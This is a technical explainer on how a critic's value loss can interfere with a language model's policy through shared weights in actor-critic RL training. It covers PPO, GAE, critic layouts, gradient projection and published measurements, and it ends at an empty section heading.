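# Gradient interference between policy and value heads that share one language model

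## Background: one language model with a policy head and a value head

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward signal scores it, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, for example to make answers more useful or to improve mathematical reasoning. Many of the algorithms are actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value function together. The policy, or actor, chooses what to write next. The value function, or critic, predicts how much reward will follow from the text so far.

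Both predictors have to process the same text, so one language model can serve as both. Most of the model is its backbone, a deep stack of layers that converts text into vectors of numbers called hidden states. A small output layer, the policy head, converts each hidden state into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Adding a critic takes only one more small layer, the value head, which converts the same hidden state into a single number. *S3AC* (2026), an actor-critic method for language-model reasoning, defines the value head in its simplest form as $v_t = w^\top h_t$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $w$ contains the head's own weights.

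Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights most reduces an error. When two heads share one backbone, reducing the value head's error changes weights that the policy also uses, so a step that improves reward prediction can change which tokens the model is most likely to produce. Researchers call this gradient interference when it makes the policy worse.

### Text generation as a decision process

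Reinforcement learning theory uses states, actions, rewards and a rule for moving from one state to the next. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) applies these terms to text in the usual way. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token produces the next state, so transitions are deterministic. All the randomness comes from the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the probabilities that a language model with weights $\theta$ assigns to possible next tokens. One complete response is an episode.

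Reward usually arrives once, at the last token, as a score for the whole response. The score may come from a reward model, a separate network trained to imitate human preferences, or from a mechanical check, such as whether the final answer is correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this sparse reward as typical and reports that the discount factor $\gamma$, which reduces the weight of later rewards, is commonly 1 for language models, so later rewards keep their full weight.

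Many implementations also subtract a small penalty from the reward at every token, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally the policy before reinforcement learning) and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from its starting point. The critic's target then includes these penalties as well as the final score.

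### What the critic contributes

A response may run to thousands of tokens and receive one number at the end, which leaves open which tokens earned it. Policy gradient methods handle this by sampling responses and moving the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient term gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the sampled token more likely. The multiplier $A_t$ scales the step and reverses it when $A_t$ is negative.

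Using the raw final score as the multiplier works on average, but it is noisy. Suppose a model solves a problem nine times in ten, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each success raises the probability of every token in the response at full strength, while a failure, which is rarer and more informative, contributes nothing. Subtracting 0.9 from each score makes a success count for 0.1 and a failure for −0.9. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\mathbb{E}_{a}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)] = 0$. The subtraction reduces the variance, which is the scatter of individual updates around their average.

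The natural baseline is the value function $V(s_t)$, the expected return (total future reward) from state $s_t$ if the current policy carries on. Write $Q(s_t, a_t)$ for the expected return after choosing token $a_t$ there. The advantage is the difference,

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t),$$

or how much better the token is than the policy's average choice. In text, where transitions are certain and $\gamma = 1$, it reduces to $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, with $r_t$ the reward at that token. Ignoring the drift penalty, the advantage of a token in mid-response is simply the change in expected score that comes from appending it. If one line of a solution lifts the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.9, that line has an advantage of 0.5.

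Nobody knows the true $V$, so a critic estimates it, and the estimate can be wrong. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced an estimator, GAE for short, with a dial for how far to rely on the critic. It starts from the one-step prediction error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

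$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the sum reduces to the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, so an inaccurate critic adds variance but no bias. At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, which has much lower variance but biases the policy gradient wherever the critic is inaccurate. Intermediate values trade bias against variance. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because averaging over more samples reduces variance but not bias.

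A critic can influence a policy in two ways. Its value estimates always affect the advantages $\hat{A}_t$, and if the critic and policy share weights, training the critic can also change weights that the policy uses. An experiment that changes how weights are shared can easily change the critic's accuracy too, in which case a difference in final performance could come from either change.

### PPO and the combined loss

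The standard actor-critic algorithm for language models is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO reuses each batch of sampled responses for several update steps, which is efficient but risks moving the policy too far on stale data. Its remedy is a cap on the incentive to move. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's probability under the current weights $\theta$ divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, so that $\rho_t = 1$ means no change. PPO maximizes

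$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\big],$$

where the clip function confines the ratio to a band of width $\epsilon$ on either side of 1. Once a good token has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before, its gradient vanishes. The same happens to a bad token whose ratio has dropped below $1-\epsilon$. On seven simulated robot tasks, the 2017 experiments gave a normalized score of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty.

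The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its value loss is the squared gap between prediction and target,

$$L^{\text{VF}}(\theta) = \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2,$$

and the target is the return that the response went on to earn, or an estimate of it. When policy and critic share a network, PPO needs a single objective for both, to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1 L_t^{\text{VF}}(\theta) + c_2 S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\big].$$

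Here $S$ is the entropy of the token distribution, a bonus that discourages the policy from concentrating probability on a few tokens, and $c_2$ is its weight. The value coefficient $c_1$ scales the value loss's effect on the shared weights relative to that of the policy term. In the PPO paper's robot experiments, $c_1$ was irrelevant because the policy and the value function had separate parameters.

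The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same sum as a loss to minimize, with one symbol for the policy's weights and another for the critic's. When the policy and critic share a model, these two sets of weights overlap. Some implementations also clip the value loss, which limits how fast the critic's predictions change but does not directly limit changes in token probabilities. *S3AC* points out that the gradient entering the backbone scales with the value head's own weights, so its strength depends on more than $c_1$.

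### Five ways to arrange policy and critic

Memory is much of the reason to share one model between the policy and the critic. PPO with human feedback normally keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the frozen reference and the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lists the need to coordinate these four models as one reason the method is hard to scale. The table counts full-size models, assuming the reward model is learned.

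| Layout | Weights the value loss can change | Full-size models in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Backbone and value head | 3 |
| Sharing with a stop-gradient | Value head only | 3 |
| One frozen base, separate adapters | The critic's adapter and head | 1, plus two small adapters |
| Two separate networks | The whole critic, none of the policy | 4 |
| No critic | None, as there is no value loss | 3 |

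If the combined objective is applied as written, the two heads share the entire backbone and both send gradients through all of it. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of small game-playing networks, describes joint training with shared parameters as common practice, especially for agents that learn from images. Features learned for one objective can help the other, but according to the same study, the two gradients may differ in scale and direction.

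A stop-gradient, also called detaching, lets the policy and value heads share a backbone while preventing the value loss from changing it. The value head reads the hidden state as usual, but the software treats that state as a constant during the update, so the value loss adjusts only the head. *ADAPT* (2026) uses this method in a multimodal language model that steers a simulated robot through dark warehouses by sound and depth sensing. It argues that separate networks would duplicate a resource-intensive backbone, and that full sharing could cause interference, particularly while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the returns. With a stop-gradient, the backbone runs once and serves both heads. The critic must work with whatever features the policy's training produces, though *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that a policy's internal states do contain recoverable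 information about value.

Adapters offer a different kind of separation. An adapter, usually LoRA, is a small set of trainable low-rank weights added to a frozen model. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) attached one adapter for the policy and another for the critic to a single frozen base. Switching both off recovers the reference and the reward model, so one base fills all four roles. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the memory for model weights to 15.9 gigabytes, compared with 53.2 for adapters on four separate bases and an estimated 111.8 for full training. Computation falls less because each role needs its own pass through the network. An update took 1.59 seconds per sample, compared with 0.38 for a variant in which the policy and critic used the same adapter. That variant counts as full sharing here because the value loss changes an adapter the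 policy depends on, even though the base stays frozen.

When the policy and critic are separate networks, the critic is a second model of the policy's size, with a scalar output in place of the policy head. Kazemnejad and colleagues call this the typical arrangement for language models, and say that the critic often starts as a copy of the initial policy or of the reward model. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, uses this arrangement. It also warms up the critic in a round of training before the policy's main run, and keeps only the critic from that round. With separate networks, no value gradient can reach the policy, and the critic affects the policy only through the advantages.

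Critic-free methods do without a value network and use reward statistics as the baseline. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

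The original GRPO experiments sampled 64 responses per question. GRPO avoids training a critic, but it does not distinguish the decisive line of a solution from the padding around it. Kazemnejad and colleagues recover that distinction without a critic by restarting generation from intermediate points and averaging the results, which requires more sampling. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the use of GRPO on a much larger general model. Yang and colleagues find that critic-free policy gradients now dominate practice, though the 2026 systems above still use critics.

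### What remains after training

The critic is normally used only during training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Don't throw away your value model!* that researchers and engineers usually discard it afterwards and deploy the policy alone. They argue for keeping it, since a search procedure that used the saved critic during text generation raised success on a sentiment-control task by about 30 percentage points.

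A separate critic affects the policy only through the advantages used in training. In a fully shared model, the value loss also changes the backbone, and the deployed model still generates text with those changed weights after the value head is deleted. The open question is when training a critic through shared weights lowers the policy's reward, and when it changes the policy in ways that the reward does not measure.

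## How a value loss changes the policy through shared weights

A critic can affect its policy through shared weights, through the advantages, or through an optimizer or gradient limit that covers both. In the last case, a large critic gradient can shrink the policy's step. Only the change to shared weights is representation interference. The other two effects can occur between networks that share no weights.

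*Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes PPO training of a Mistral model whose policy and value function share a backbone. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only the value head and one set of rank-16 LoRA adapters in the attention layers. Unless the code blocks the value gradient from reaching the adapters, the value loss changes the same weights that shape the policy's text.

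### Effects that need no shared weights

The policy update relies on the critic's estimates, and the critic is trained on targets that change with the policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) treats this as a feedback loop in which the critic's errors and its lag behind the current policy both affect the policy update.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, measured one such error in Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that they trained on mathematics. They used the restart-and-average method of Kazemnejad and colleagues to estimate the true chance of success at points inside a response. That chance often jumped sharply from one reasoning step to the next. The critic's prediction stayed nearly flat, which makes the advantages miss the decisive steps.

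Part of their explanation is that every token in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalizes any variation within the response. With unlimited data and capacity, the true values would still minimize the expected loss, so this term matters only while learning is incomplete and cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues applied the value loss to only three well-separated tokens per response. The critic's error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and the policy improved at both 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had not changed the policy objective, and the critic had its own weights, so the improvement came through the advantages. In a shared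 model, the same change would also have reduced the value gradient entering the backbone, and researchers could easily have credited the gain to reduced interference.

The value loss can also affect the policy update through the optimizer, because training code usually limits the norm (length) of the gradient. If the norm exceeds a threshold, the code scales every component down by the same factor. Suppose the policy gradient has norm 0.5, the critic gradient has norm 10, and the threshold is 1. Limiting the two gradients separately leaves the policy gradient unchanged, but limiting them together, with a combined norm of about 10, shrinks both about tenfold and reduces the policy gradient's norm to about 0.05.

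While training a 250-million-parameter GPT-2 model on arithmetic puzzles, Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, found that the reinforcement learning library TRIL used a single optimizer for separate policy and critic networks. When the gradients were clipped together, the larger one caused the smaller one to shrink too. They gave each network its own optimizer, which they describe as a bug fix, but they don't report accuracy before and after, so the size of the harm is unknown. It may have been modest, since they used a version of Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This largely cancels a constant shrinkage, but not one that varies from batch to batch.

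When the policy and value heads share weights, Adam also couples their updates. A large value gradient at a weight raises Adam's running average of squared gradients there, which shortens the policy's step at that weight even when the two gradients do not conflict.

### What the value loss sends into the backbone

Take a linear value head $v = w \cdot h$ and a single token with observed return $R$. Let $e = v - R$ be the error and $\tfrac12 e^2$ the loss, where the half only removes a factor of 2 from the derivatives. As *S3AC* sets out,

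$$\nabla_w \tfrac12 e^2 = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h \tfrac12 e^2 = e\,w.$$

The gradient for the value head's weights $w$ is the error times the hidden state. The backbone receives the error times $w$, which backpropagation uses to compute gradients for every layer below. At any one token, the value loss therefore pushes the hidden state only along the direction of $w$. The policy changes if moving the hidden state along that direction changes the relative scores of the possible next tokens.

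Now let $\theta$ be the shared weights, $g_\pi$ the gradient of the policy loss (the PPO objective with its sign reversed) and $g_V$ the gradient of the value loss. One step of size $\eta$ with value coefficient $c$ moves the weights to $\theta - \eta(g_\pi + c\,g_V)$. To first order, the policy loss changes by

$$\Delta L_\pi \approx -\eta \|g_\pi\|^2 - \eta c\; g_\pi \cdot g_V.$$

The first term is the change in policy loss due to the policy gradient. The second is the change due to the value gradient, which equals minus the step size times the value coefficient times the inner product of the two gradients. The value step therefore lowers the policy loss when the inner product is positive and raises it when the inner product is negative.

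For one sampled token $a$ the inner product has a simple form. With $\lambda = 1$ and no drift penalty, the advantage is $A = R - v$, which is exactly $-e$. The same number therefore multiplies both gradients at the start of an update:

$$g_\pi \cdot g_V = A^2 \; \nabla_\theta v \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The sign depends on whether weight changes that raise the predicted value also raise the probability of the sampled token. Whether the response succeeds or fails does not determine the sign, because $A$ is squared. A batch adds further terms, since an error at one token changes weights that compute the hidden states of all the others.

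### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with output vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the hidden state is $h = (1,0)$, and the value head is $w = (0, 0.5)$. The token scores are 1 and 0, so the first token has a probability of 73.1%. The predicted value is 0 and the observed return is 1, so $e = -1$. Assume the update can change $h$ freely.

| Value step of size 1 applied to | Hidden state | Value head | Predicted value | First token |
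|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 0.5)$ | 0 | 73.1% |
| Hidden state only | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 62.2% |
| Head only ($h$ detached) | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ | 1 | 73.1% |
| Both | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ | 1.25 | 62.2% |

The gradient on $h$ is $e\,w = (0, -0.5)$, so the step moves $h$ to $(1, 0.5)$. The second token's score rises from 0 to 0.5, and the first token's probability falls by almost 11 percentage points, even though the calculation used no advantage. The policy changes by about 0.026 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $h$ detached, the step moves $w$ by $(1,0)$ instead, so the prediction matches the target exactly and the policy does not change.

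This example is easier for the head than real training. A linear head can fit one target at one hidden state without any change to the backbone, and a step size of 1 is exactly right here because $h$ has length 1. A real head has to fit millions of tokens with one $w$. If the backbone gives the same hidden state to a promising line of reasoning and a hopeless one, the head predicts the same value for both whatever $w$ is, and only a change in the backbone can separate them.

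Suppose the policy now samples a token, and both tokens lead to a return of 1. If it samples the first, the inner product of the policy and value gradients on $h$ is −0.134, which is a conflict. If it samples the second, the inner product is +0.366. These average to zero when weighted by the token probabilities, 73.1% and 26.9%. The policy gradient also averages to zero, because neither token is better than the other. According to the first-order formula, the value step does not hurt the policy objective on average, but it still lowers the first token's probability from 73.1% to 62.2%.

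This happens because the inner product measures the change in the policy's loss on the current batch, not the change in the policy itself. For small steps, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the changes in token scores, with the variance taken under the old policy. Here that gives 0.025, close to the exact 0.026. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the step size and is positive whenever the relative token scores change.

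### Direction, size and curvature

The usual measure of conflict is the cosine of the angle between two gradients,

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_\pi \cdot g_V}{\|g_\pi\|\,\|g_V\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposed. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine is negative. The cosine leaves out size. By the first-order formula, the value loss wipes out the policy's progress only when $c\,\|g_V\|\,|\cos\phi|$ exceeds $\|g_\pi\|$. At a cosine of −0.1, the weighted value gradient has to be more than ten times as long as the policy gradient.

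Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is not harmful on its own, since following the summed gradient still reduces the summed loss. In their account the damage comes when conflict coincides with a large difference in size and with high curvature, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. The next term in the expansion shows why curvature matters. A value step taken alone changes the policy loss by

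$$-\eta c\; g_\pi \cdot g_V + \tfrac12 \eta^2 c^2\, g_V^\top H_\pi\, g_V,$$

where $H_\pi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the policy loss. When the gradients are orthogonal the first term vanishes and the second remains. A small learning rate suppresses it, and a long value gradient brings it back.

Value gradients can become very large. Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers to control simulated robots with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from replayed experience. When both losses updated a shared transformer, gradient norms grew to extreme values and performance collapsed. Training was stable when the actor and critic had separate transformers, and when they shared one that only the actor's gradient updated. Kachaev and colleagues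 attribute the collapse to conflicting gradients, but they logged the gradients' norms and not the angles between them, so their evidence supports a problem of scale better than one of direction. TD3's critic also learns from its own predictions for later states, which can amplify errors in a way that regression on observed returns does not.

Auxiliary heads other than critics can also damage the backbone. *Wiring Matters* (2026) added a head that predicts affordances, the ways in which objects can be used, to a pretrained vision-language model that controls a robot. Average task success was 93.1% without the extra head, 96.2% with the head's gradient blocked, and 85.5% with the gradient flowing into the backbone. In the last case, success at the object level held up, but the model's understanding of instructions got worse. The experiment has no value loss, so it is only an analogy, but it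 shows that a side objective can erode particular abilities of a large pretrained backbone.

Lowering $c$ reduces all of these effects, but it can also increase errors in the advantages by making the critic less accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a dominant critic loss may produce features that suit value prediction rather than policy improvement, while a dominant policy loss may leave the critic inaccurate and destabilize training.

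### Gradient scale in a 35-billion-parameter critic

*S3AC* reports measurements of a large language model's critic, mainly from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only part of its weights for each token. The critic was a separate model with a new linear head of 2,048 parameters. During the first 10 critic updates, the head accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm.

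The two gradient formulas explain most of this imbalance. The head's gradient scales with the hidden state, while the backbone's scales with the head's weights, which start near zero. Squaring also exaggerates the imbalance, since a component with 1% of the squared gradient norm has 10% of the gradient's length. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) derives a bound showing that a language model's ordinary output head also receives much larger gradients than its intermediate layers.

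The researchers saw two problems with the imbalance. A badly scaled head makes wild first predictions, and a gradient limit triggered by the head shrinks the much smaller backbone gradient along with it. They tested four initial scales for the head's random weights, with $H = 2{,}048$ the size of the hidden state:

| Initial standard deviation | Value loss, first 20 steps | Value loss, last 20 steps | Gradient norm, first 20 steps | Steps clipped |
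|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(H+1)$, about 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 5.8 | 2.0% |
| $0.1/(H+1)$ | 0.47 | 0.23 | 5.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 17.5 | 26.3% |

Rewards were +1 or −1 and the loss was half the squared error, so a critic that always predicted zero would have a loss of 0.5. The head that started at 0.01 had a higher loss than that over its first 20 steps. By the end, the four losses were close.

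The clipping test is less convincing. Raising the threshold from 1, a common setting for policies, to 10 cut the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%. The final value loss was 0.20 at both thresholds and without clipping, so clipping made no visible difference to how well the critic fitted its targets.

The complete *S3AC* method beat GRPO-X, a modernized GRPO, on every model tested. The average score rose from 76.4 to 80.5 on the 35B model and from 85.1 to 87.3 on the 397B model. Gains were smaller on two 1.5B models, from 42.7 to 43.3 and from 29.5 to 31.4. Part of the 35B gain came from prompt selection rather than better advantages. *S3AC* uses the critic's value for the prompt alone, together with past results, to favour prompts of medium difficulty. With prompts sampled uniformly, the 35B model scored 79.0, so prompt selection accounts for roughly 1.5 of the 4.1 points.

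The critic helped more when the policy wrote only one response per prompt, which leaves no group average to act as a baseline. In that setting, the 35B model scored 80.9 with the critic and 70.4 with the better of two critic-free methods. On a 1.5B model, however, one of the critic-free methods scored slightly higher, 30.4 to 29.8. Broader pretraining data for the critic also helped. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, so the researchers added responses from stronger policies, which raised the final 35B average from 79.9 to 80.8. Each policy update takes 27–40% longer than with GRPO-X. The experiments did not systematically measure variation between training runs.

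Because the critic was separate, its value gradient never reached the policy. The 99% figure measures gradient scale, not damage to a policy. If anything, a gradient concentrated in the head is harmless to a shared backbone, except through a joint clipping limit. The formula $e\,w$ implies that a head starting at zero would send no gradient into a shared backbone on its first update, though this protection would fade as $w$ grew. Separation also allowed *S3AC* to train the critic with five times the policy's learning rate and two passes over each batch instead of one. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shared network forces both objectives to use the same batch size and number of passes.

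How much the value loss interferes with the policy depends on the ratio of the value gradient's length to the policy gradient's length in the shared backbone. This ratio may exceed one for long responses. Li and colleagues found that value gradients from nearby tokens point in similar directions, with the similarity falling as the tokens get further apart. *Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026) assumes that policy gradients from different tokens are roughly orthogonal. Averaging $T$ aligned gradients preserves their length, while averaging $T$ orthogonal ones divides it by $\sqrt{T}$, a factor of 100 for a response of 10,000 tokens. Actual value gradients would fall between these extremes, and the orthogonality of policy gradients is an assumption, so this factor is not an estimate of the ratio, which would have to be measured.

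### Removing the conflicting part

If the trouble is a negative inner product, one remedy is to delete the part of the gradient responsible. Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), computes each objective's gradient separately and checks the sign of the cosine. When it is negative, the method replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j,$$

which is what remains of $g_i$ after removing its component along $g_j$. It treats $g_j$ in the same way. Gradients that agree pass through unchanged.

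In the worked example, when the policy samples the first token, PCGrad's projection changes the value gradient on the hidden state from $(0, -0.5)$ to $(-0.25, -0.25)$. The value step then raises both token scores by 0.25, so the first token's probability stays at 73.1%, but the critic's prediction reaches only 0.125 instead of 0.25. The projection fully protects the policy here only because a policy over two tokens can change in just one direction. With a vocabulary of many thousands, a step orthogonal to the policy gradient can still change probabilities that the current batch does not test. When the policy samples the second token, the gradients don't conflict, so PCGrad leaves the value step unchanged.

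PCGrad's theory concerns the sum of the two losses, but a developer who discards the critic after training cares only about the policy. Yu and colleagues prove that one projected step leaves the summed loss lower than an ordinary step would if, among other conditions, the cosine between the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ is below $-2\|g_1\|\|g_2\|/(\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2)$, the curvature is high and the step is large. Gradients of equal length meet the cosine condition only if they point in exactly opposite directions, but if one is ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 is enough. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyze in general.

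One-sided projection suits an auxiliary loss better. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) projects only the auxiliary gradient, then caps its norm at that of the main gradient, though it applies this to automated planning, not language models. In an actor-critic model, this method would leave the policy gradient unchanged and limit the direction and size of the value gradient. It would need a separate backward pass for each loss.

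Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used gradient projection for conflicts other than the one between policy and value losses. Yu and colleagues, who introduced the projection method PCGrad, reported gains of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning, but they projected gradients between tasks, separately for the actor and the critic. *DORA* (2026), which trains a controller to drop unneeded image patches from vision models, applies PCGrad within PPO to two policy heads on a shared encoder, but not to the critic's updates.

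### Measured angles between policy and value gradients

No one appears to have published a measurement of the cosine between policy and value gradients in a language model. The closest measurement is from Atari games, where *CASA* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tracked the angle between policy-improvement and value-learning gradients in networks with a shared backbone. It did this under PPO and under R2D2, an algorithm that learns action values. The cosine was positive on the whole throughout training, so the two objectives helped each other on average.

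That result is evidence against the idea that gradients normally conflict in a shared network, but it may not carry over to pretrained language models. The networks were small and started from random weights, so both objectives still had useful features to learn, whereas a pretrained language model already has many features that training could damage. Xiao and colleagues also measured gradients for action values $Q(s,a)$, and had to modify PPO to obtain them. A gradient that raises an action's value is clearly related to one that makes that action more likely. A language model's critic normally predicts $V(s)$, whose gradient is the same whichever token comes next. Its inner product with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ therefore averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, and any systematic agreement or conflict has to come from differences in the advantages.

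*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science, logic and code, and measured the cosine similarity between the weight changes for pairs of tasks. The cosines were around $10^{-5}$ for tasks learned by reinforcement learning, and 0.1 or more in magnitude for tasks learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The paper explains this partly by the fact that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, which cancels the direction common to all the responses. A value loss is a supervised regression without this cancellation, so the near-orthogonality of reinforcement learning updates is little evidence that policy and value gradients are also nearly orthogonal.

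Even a measured cosine near zero would not rule out a conflict between the policy and value gradients. Two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions have a typical cosine of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and *Holder Policy Optimisation* relies on this fact when it assumes orthogonality. But gradients are not random directions, and the value gradients in Li and colleagues' critic are aligned. Noise from small batches also pulls the measured cosine towards zero, which can hide a consistent conflict that accumulates over thousands of updates.

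The cosine between the policy and value gradients is practical to compute, even when the gradients are split across many devices. *GAC* (2026) computes the cosine between successive policy gradients during language model training. Each device calculates three inner products on its own portion, and one communication step adds them up. The same procedure would work for a policy gradient and a value gradient from the same batch, restricted to the backbone so that the value head does not dominate the norm. Reporting the two norms and the KL divergence from a value-only step as well would show the gradients' sizes and how much the policy itself moves, which the cosine does not measure.

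## The case for a separate critic in language model training

A separate critic keeps bad value updates from damaging the policy's backbone, which holds what the model learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of text. A new value head starts with random weights and learns from noisy rewards, and any damage its gradient does to a shared backbone remains after the head is discarded. Reward can correct this damage only where it affects answers to the training prompts, so damage to abilities that those prompts never exercise is not corrected. Nobody has measured how often value gradients harm a language model's policy, so this argument rests on what could be lost.

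This argument does not require policy and value gradients to conflict on average, since thousands of small, undirected changes to token probabilities could also add up. The drawback of a separate critic is the memory needed for a second trained model.

### From a shared network to two networks

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on human judgments. The model learned to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The model's policy and value function shared a network, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

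The policy still learned while sharing a model with the value head. After it was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter model on a reward whose optimum they could estimate. After 2 million sampled continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the best available at its distance from the original model. Longer training largely closed that gap, so if value gradients contributed to it, they slowed learning more than they limited the reward the policy could eventually reach.

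Stiennon and colleagues trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They gave the critic its own Transformer, the same size as the policy, to stop value updates from "partially destroying the pretrained policy early in training". In an appendix, they plotted the reward earned with shared and separate parameters and concluded that separate networks clearly did better.

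This is direct evidence from a language model, but it is limited. The appendix omits the model size, the number of runs and the shared network's value coefficient. The number of runs matters because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same drift penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. A policy that drifts further can usually collect more reward, so a fair comparison needs the KL divergence from the starting model as well as the reward.

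The critics in the two designs may also have started from different weights. A separate critic can start as a copy of the reward model, which has already learned to recognize a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues list this as another benefit of separation and did it in their main runs, but they do not say whether they did it in the comparison. If they did, the higher reward could come from the critic's initialization as well as from keeping value gradients out of the policy. A new value head's poor early predictions are also used to compute the advantages, so even an early drop in reward would not show that value gradients had damaged the backbone.

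Two more runs would help distinguish between these explanations. In one, a separate critic would start from the supervised model with a new head, which removes the advantage of starting from the reward model. In the other, the policy and critic would share a network, with a stop-gradient to protect the policy from the critic's gradients without giving the critic its own backbone.

Separate critics became standard anyway. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022, as one example. Their popularity is weak evidence of interference, since separate critics are also easier to initialize and tune.

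### How a new head distorts pretrained features

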